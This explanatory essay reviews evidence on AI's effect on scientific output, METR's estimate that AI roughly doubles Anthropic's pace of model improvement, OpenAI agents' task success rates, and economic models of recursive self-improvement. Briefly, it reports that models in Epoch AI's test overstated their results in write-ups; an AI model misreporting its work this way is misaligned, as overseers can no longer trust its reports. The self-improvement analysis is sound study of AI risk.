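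Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, which goes beyond what they measured. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are under 1% of the total. AI papers could all cluster around a few problems without science losing any topics, as long as other scientists kept working on the rest. Another result points the other way, because later papers that cite an AI paper spread over slightly more ground (3.46%) than those that cite other papers. Some crowding could also be useful, since Hao and colleagues point out that overlapping work may help with replication and with finding practical solutions.

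### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots more directly. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three servers, covering January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI-assisted writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They compared each author's output before and after their first paper that showed signs of AI, using similar authors whose papers showed none as a control group.

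Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on the social-science server SSRN. The gains were larger, up to 89.3%, for researchers with Asian names, whom the team used as a rough stand-in for people writing in a second language. They were as low as 23.7% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

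Comparing each author with their own past is better than comparing users with non-users. The timing is still a weakness, because the team could detect that an author had started using AI only when that author posted a paper, and people may adopt AI just as they enter a productive period.

The study also tested the old rule of thumb that careful, complex prose tends to accompany careful research. It measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, and quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

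Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often hides weak research. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it. The reversal shows that an editor can no longer use elaborate prose as a quick sign of quality and has to spend more time on the research itself, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

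The study's findings on reading habits differ somewhat from those of the *Nature* paper. Scientists who had started using AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was slightly newer but no more famous. Chatbots may widen what scientists read even if older machine learning drew them towards the same datasets. But AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) notes that the team counted only citations it could confirm were real and is studying invented ones separately.

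### arXiv's cap

Growth in submissions has since accelerated. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new limit, gives the number of papers the server received each September:

| September | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years and then almost doubled again in the next two. Its staff and volunteer moderators also received nearly 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

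The limit did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. Perhaps most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

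These figures don't measure how much of the growth is worthwhile. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of published science depend on how much spare time moderators have, even though AI may really have helped researchers get from a question to a result faster. Part of the growth also reflects interest in AI as a subject, since submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years.

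### More code and more review

Software companies keep detailed records of each step between writing code and releasing it, so researchers can see where a gain disappears. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

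By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The keenest early users of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it, so the team estimated AI's effect by comparing developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may or may not have caused it.

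The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise. This is moderately good evidence that the extra code worked, although a defect that takes a year to cause trouble would not show up in the reversals. The gain was small and uncertain in older code, which is consistent with the slowdown METR measured among programmers working on mature projects.

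The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

A slow step causes more delay here than Amdahl's law suggests, because work piles up in front of it. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and can review 25. If AI doubles the number written to 40, the team finishes 25 a week, a gain of 25%, and the queue grows by 15 a week. After ten weeks, 150 are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks for review. The team can clear the queue by reviewing less carefully or by handing reviews to AI, and the company in the study appears to have done some of both.

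### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI, for developers who use autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

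| Output | Multiple |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains between code and a release, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this later work is 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other at all. For a single step in which both count equally, output is

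$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is the work AI speeds up and *H* is the human work that follows. If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the same decline from code to releases, so it isn't independent evidence that human work is the cause. Developers may also be writing more code they don't intend to release.

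Counting software releases still only measures output. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to discover the good ones, and we can't tell which from the data.

### The argument that AI could slow science

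Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that if AI adds output at a step that wasn't limiting progress, it could make matters worse rather than change little. They point to what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially but several studies find that breakthroughs have not kept pace. A shortage of papers is therefore unlikely to be what holds science back. Yet universities and funders reward scientists for publishing, and AI makes publishing easier. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

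Extra papers can reduce progress, and not just fail to add to it, only if they hinder other researchers, for example by taking up their reading time. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a month, 20 of them good, and its members have time to read 50. If they choose at random, they read about 10 good papers. If AI doubles the total to 200 and raises the number of good papers to 30, the 50 they read will include only 7 or 8 good ones, so they learn less even though the field has produced more good research.

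Scientists don't choose papers at random, so the harm depends on how well they can still tell which are good. That is harder now that polished writing no longer signals quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation, which would hurt many of the newcomers AI has helped. AI also lets people run analyses they don't fully understand, and someone then has to find the mistakes. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, says that human checking of AI-generated papers is already making publishing slower and more expensive.

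The weakest part of the argument is the paradox itself. The slowdown began before today's AI, and another possible explanation is that scientists made the easier discoveries first, so each new one takes more work. In that case, the growth in papers kept progress from falling further, and more output would still help.

Writing also slowed some researchers down. If a chemist needs three months to write up a finished experiment in English and AI cuts that to three weeks, others can use the result sooner. The large gains among probable second-language writers suggest that this is common.

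It may also be too early to look for outcomes. Most drugs that chemists began designing with AI in 2023 would not reach patients until the mid-2030s even if everything went well. He et al. compare their company's slow start with the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Blekhman draws on the same history to explain the "yet" at the end of his title. This is a good reason not to treat flat outcomes as proof of failure. But someone could make the same argument for any technology in its first few years, so it isn't evidence that the gains will come.

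The measures also miss some gains. Public releases leave out the software that companies build for their own use, and the code a biologist writes to analyse one experiment may never be released. Citations take years to accumulate and reflect fashion as well as value. The missed benefit could be substantial, but it probably doesn't match the 180% rise in coding activity, because someone also has to check internal software.

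AI could instead speed up the checking. Mathijs de Vaan, a co-author of the study, told AIChE that the next step is to see whether language models can pick out the more rigorous papers. The software company's experience is mildly encouraging, since AI took over much of its reviewing and the share of reversals did not rise. Models have done poorly at judging research proposals, but a finished paper comes with data and code, so a model can rerun the analysis.

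## How much AI is speeding up AI research itself

AI companies also write far more code than they used to, but they can judge the outcome sooner than a drug company can, because they finish a new model every few months. Researchers can roughly measure whether models are improving faster than before, but it is much harder to tell whether they are improving faster than they would have without AI.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR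 neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and says it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### What the capability index measures

METR's main public evidence is a capability index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would mislead, because few models take every test and the newest ones take the hardest. Indexes of this type usually estimate a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. The expected score is

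$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where *a* reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below should score 27%. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must then be two units more difficult. A new model that scores 73% on the hard benchmark is two units more capable than the old one, even if it never took the easy test.

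The slope is the number of index points that a company's best models gain per year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's figures from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. A gain of 8 points, which used to take about six months, would now take a little over three. If the trend changed with Opus 4.6 instead, the slope rose by a factor of 4.28, because the new line then had to fit one very large jump.

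By October 2026 METR had more models to analyze, including some that Anthropic had never released. In its main analysis, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

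That assumption matters so much because an index point has no natural size. Suppose scores rise 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, so the pace of progress seems to have doubled. If the harder benchmarks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, and those 30 points should count as 20, progress has sped up by only a third.

The index also becomes less precise when models get nearly everything right. In the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark implies about the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, so a few mislabelled questions can move the result a lot. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR's capability update from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

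When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the figure of 1.9 could exaggerate the speed-up.

### One big jump or faster progress?

A single very good model can make a trend look steeper without any lasting change in the pace of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. When the unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit that explanation, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

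There may have been both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, refits METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and gets a slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks after staff first had an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, gives 1.69. dprkay had Claude draw these fits and chose which models to include, so they are no more authoritative than METR's, but they show that a reasonable reader of the same chart can get a noticeably smaller number than METR did.

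Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same one-time gain from reasoning training.

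This is a serious alternative to AI assistance as an explanation, because a similar speed-up has already happened without much help from AI. It might also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The two sides disagree about what has kept progress fast since then.

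Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, would not settle this either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of it, a month after OpenAI published its own. These curves don't depend on a changing set of benchmarks, but they leave out reinforcement learning, the stage that nostalgebraist suspects.

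### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It says it is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The rest is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has read only the public, redacted version.

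The employees METR interviewed did not agree either. One said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", as dprkay noticed.

If 80% is right, the speed-up due to AI is still smaller than 1.9, because 1.9 compares the present with the past and not with a present without AI. Call the old rate of progress 1. The increase is 0.9, and if AI causes 80% of it, the other causes add 0.18 by themselves. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes it

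$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share were only half, the figure would be about 1.3. (This treats the causes as separate amounts that add up, and ignores whatever AI contributed before October 2025.)

Another difficulty is that METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the whole period. If other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and AI now causes most of the acceleration, AI's contribution must have grown while the others faded. The data are noisy enough to hide such a change, and dprkay suspects that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. That would fit a growing contribution from AI better than a constant 1.9 does.

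### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says it did so for most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, so readers at least know where the gaps are:

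| METR's conclusion | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Released Claude models have improved faster since late 2025 | Yes, from public benchmark scores |
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast, counting unreleased models | Partly: they can refit the chart but not rerun the tests |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | No: Anthropic keeps the detailed figures private |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | No: Anthropic redacted the reasoning |
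| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | No: Anthropic redacted the analysis |

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, because any competitor would value a list of what sped up the company's research, especially if the evidence was strong. The redactions therefore don't imply that the hidden evidence is weak, but it may not be decisive either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

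Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free AI use. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic also decided which questions METR could pursue. Partway through METR's visit, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, even though the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. If they worked separately from METR and reached similar figures, the public would have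 better reason to trust the result, even without seeing the data.

### Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up its own research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

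METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that the report considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

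When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it said its progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, the public version of its next risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. When METR did its own calculations with the private figures, one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

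The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, so "not yet" meant that the company was still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If the central estimate was right, the public wording was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. Readers learned both only three months later.

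### Twelve times faster, according to the staff

Anthropic's employees report much bigger effects on their own work. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by 4. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, the average answer was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster.

METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and those most enthusiastic about the tools may be more likely to vote. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company could be progressing only twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, and a training run takes as long as before.

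Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reports but have others. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, works out what this could mean for researchers' output. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up the other half of their work at all. In a standard economic model, total output then rises by

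$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimate hardly depends on how well one kind of work can replace another, although economists usually worry about this in such models. If code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so the amount of code could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding vastly faster. That would free so much time for other work that the estimate would still be about 2.8.

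The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though that estimate is very uncertain. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the true increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa estimates an uplift of around 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

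In the GitHub data, lines of code rose 17-fold. The same formula would predict about 4 times the output, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Anthropic's researchers differ from the average GitHub user, but the formula could overestimate their output too.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI publishes more detail about the tasks its researchers give to AI. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that in mid-August its coding agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot over that period. Fewer people were asking for help on one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team had closed its help sessions because attendance had fallen. High-level planning made up a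 tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates by type of work. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights the range of success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

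A success rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. Suppose that each task takes a person three hours, and that someone who delegates it spends either 15 minutes or an hour explaining it and checking the result. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time a person spends on each task is then:

| Type of work | Success rate | With 15 minutes of checking | With an hour of checking |
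|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 53 minutes | 98 minutes |
| All tasks of this length | 46% | 112 minutes | 157 minutes |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 150 minutes | 195 minutes |

Each would take 180 minutes by hand. Delegating the monitoring saves a lot of time whether checking is fast or slow, while delegating the inference code saves little and can take longer than doing it by hand if checking is slow. Researchers presumably learn which tasks are worth delegating, so the 46% depends partly on their choices. The rise since March is more impressive if they have also moved to harder tasks within the same time range, and less impressive if they have learned to avoid the ones that fail.

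In the September report, an AI classifier decided which tasks counted as successes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI still says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", but it defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which allows for a good deal of human guidance.

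### Tests of open-ended research

AI models have done worse on tests that leave the thinking to them. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

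Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task and had prior exposure to the human method, which is a form of leakage. The human method is also a demanding baseline because it worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to find anything as good.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions provide little evidence of how often agents would fail, but the outcome matches Epoch AI's finding that programming was not the main obstacle.

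AI has done much better when the goal is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The human baseline is strong, but the agents could test a method, see its score and try again, which they couldn't do with a fault that nobody can yet measure.

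### Helping researchers without replacing them

Most of these results are compatible. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take may make faster progress even if the AI produces no good ideas itself. METR's account of Anthropic mainly describes this kind of help. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life". OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

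Some of the difference may also come from the models. In October, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models that were more capable than Claude Fable 5, the model Epoch AI tested. Nobody has published a test of those models on Epoch AI's problem, so it isn't clear how much better they would do.

Open-ended tests raise a doubt about METR's main measure. Benchmarks consist of tasks that someone can specify and score, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train a model to do. The index could therefore rise twice as fast while the ability to choose a good research question improves much more slowly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's finding significant but similarly questions how well it applies to complex work. METR itself calls the link between benchmark scores and wider ability uncertain.

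The tests also don't help to choose between METR's 80% and nostalgebraist's late-arriving gain from reasoning training, because an AI that is poor at independent research might still be speeding up the researchers who use it, by a lot or only a little. Anthropic could learn more by giving its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month or two before the rest. It could then count how many ideas each half tests and how many of those ideas improve the next model. The experiment would miss benefits that take longer to appear, and because teams share code, some of the newest model's help would reach the teams without it. But it would give Anthropic a comparison group, which its staff polls and METR's trend line both lack.

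## From measured speed-ups to forecasts of self-improving AI

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters used its estimate to predict when AI would take over AI research. They first worked out how much AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Then they had to judge whether those researchers would build AI that speeds them up even more.

### How much faster researchers must be working

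Cotra starts from the two sources of progress in AI. A company can train its models with more computing power, or it can find better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of the same computing power. The two effects multiply, so their growth rates add up. Let *f* be the share of total growth that comes from software. If total growth doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole increase, so it must improve

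$$\frac{1+f}{f}$$

times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if software used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds.

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to labour to the power *a*. To make software improve 3 times as fast with the same experimental computing power, labour must rise by a factor of 3 to the power 1/*a*. Cotra treats labour and experiments as about equally important, so *a* is one half and labour must rise by a factor of 9. The table shows the required increase in labour for other inputs, including the factor of 1.6 implied by METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, and 1.3, the low end of METR's range.

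| Speed-up of total progress | *f* | *a* | Speed-up of software | Speed-up of researchers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Cotra imagines everyone at the company thinking, reading and typing nine times faster, which is different from hiring nine times as many researchers. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to remove 89% of the time their work used to take. Cotra adds that easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace, and guesses that the speed-up needed today may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff gave a figure of 12 in an informal poll in October, but Cotra's figure depends on assumed exponents, so the agreement between them is weak evidence.

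Outsiders can partly check only one of these inputs, the speed-up of total progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates for *f*. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and estimates of yearly software progress include factors of 3 and 10. A factor of 3 makes *f* equal to ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 0.42, and a factor of 10 makes it about 0.6. Software would then have to improve 3.4 or 2.7 times as fast, respectively, so the choice of estimate makes only a modest difference.

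The exponent *a* matters far more, and nobody has measured it well. If staff really are 12 times as fast, but *a* is 0.3 and *f* is two-thirds, software improves 2.1 times as fast and total progress is 1.7 times as fast, so AI alone could not have doubled it. Kwa's best guess, based on Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026, was an uplift of about 2.5 times. With *f* and *a* both at one half, that would make total progress only 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October, which may explain some of the gap between Kwa's figure and METR's.

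### When an acceleration keeps itself going

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill point out that some people use it for any help AI gives to AI research, and others only for progress that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped hiring and buying chips.

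The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Such an explosion requires each improvement to raise research ability by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one. If each new idea takes twice as much work to find as the last, and each makes researchers only 1.5 times as productive, progress slows down.

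80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames the condition as whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If AI does all the research, algorithms that are twice as good let the same chips do twice as much AI research, and the cycle can repeat. The site says that estimates from past research allow for less than a doubling in quality, but that there is a good chance of more.

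AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues need a longer condition:

$$r \times c \times e > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises the efficiency of algorithms. *c* converts efficiency into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point. The team sets *r* at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and estimates *c* at 6.5. The condition then holds if *e* is above 0.15, meaning that each new index point makes research over about 15% more productive.

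To see how far away that is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the product *r* × *c* × *e* is about 0.6. An improvement that doubles efficiency would then lead to a further 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, and so on, for 2.5 doublings in all. With a product above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

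The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one input to research. If staff are really 2.5 times as productive and labour counts for half, the gain is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the condition requires. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think each point now brings a larger gain than it used to, a trend that an average can hide, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

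The estimate of *r* is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, *r* is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and each index point has to add only 7%, so the reported 9% would already be enough. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, as one study found for small models, each point has to add about 40%. The growth of research inputs is uncertain too, because AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If inputs are now growing much faster than algorithms, *r* is below 1.

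*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that even in a self-sustaining loop, capability can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time each round takes falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each round doubles capability. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If every round takes at least a month, because a new model takes at least that long to train, capability soon doubles once a month, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

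### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The estimate of *r* treats researchers and experimental computing power as one combined input. AI increases the supply of thinking much faster than the supply of chips, so a forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, or how well one can replace the other. If labour and experiments start out equally important and the number of chips stays fixed, effective research effort rises as follows:

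| Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used far more of it per employee. That suggests an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for more thinking to make up for a shortage of chips. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at a realistic scale needed more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of nearly full size instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically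 no different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

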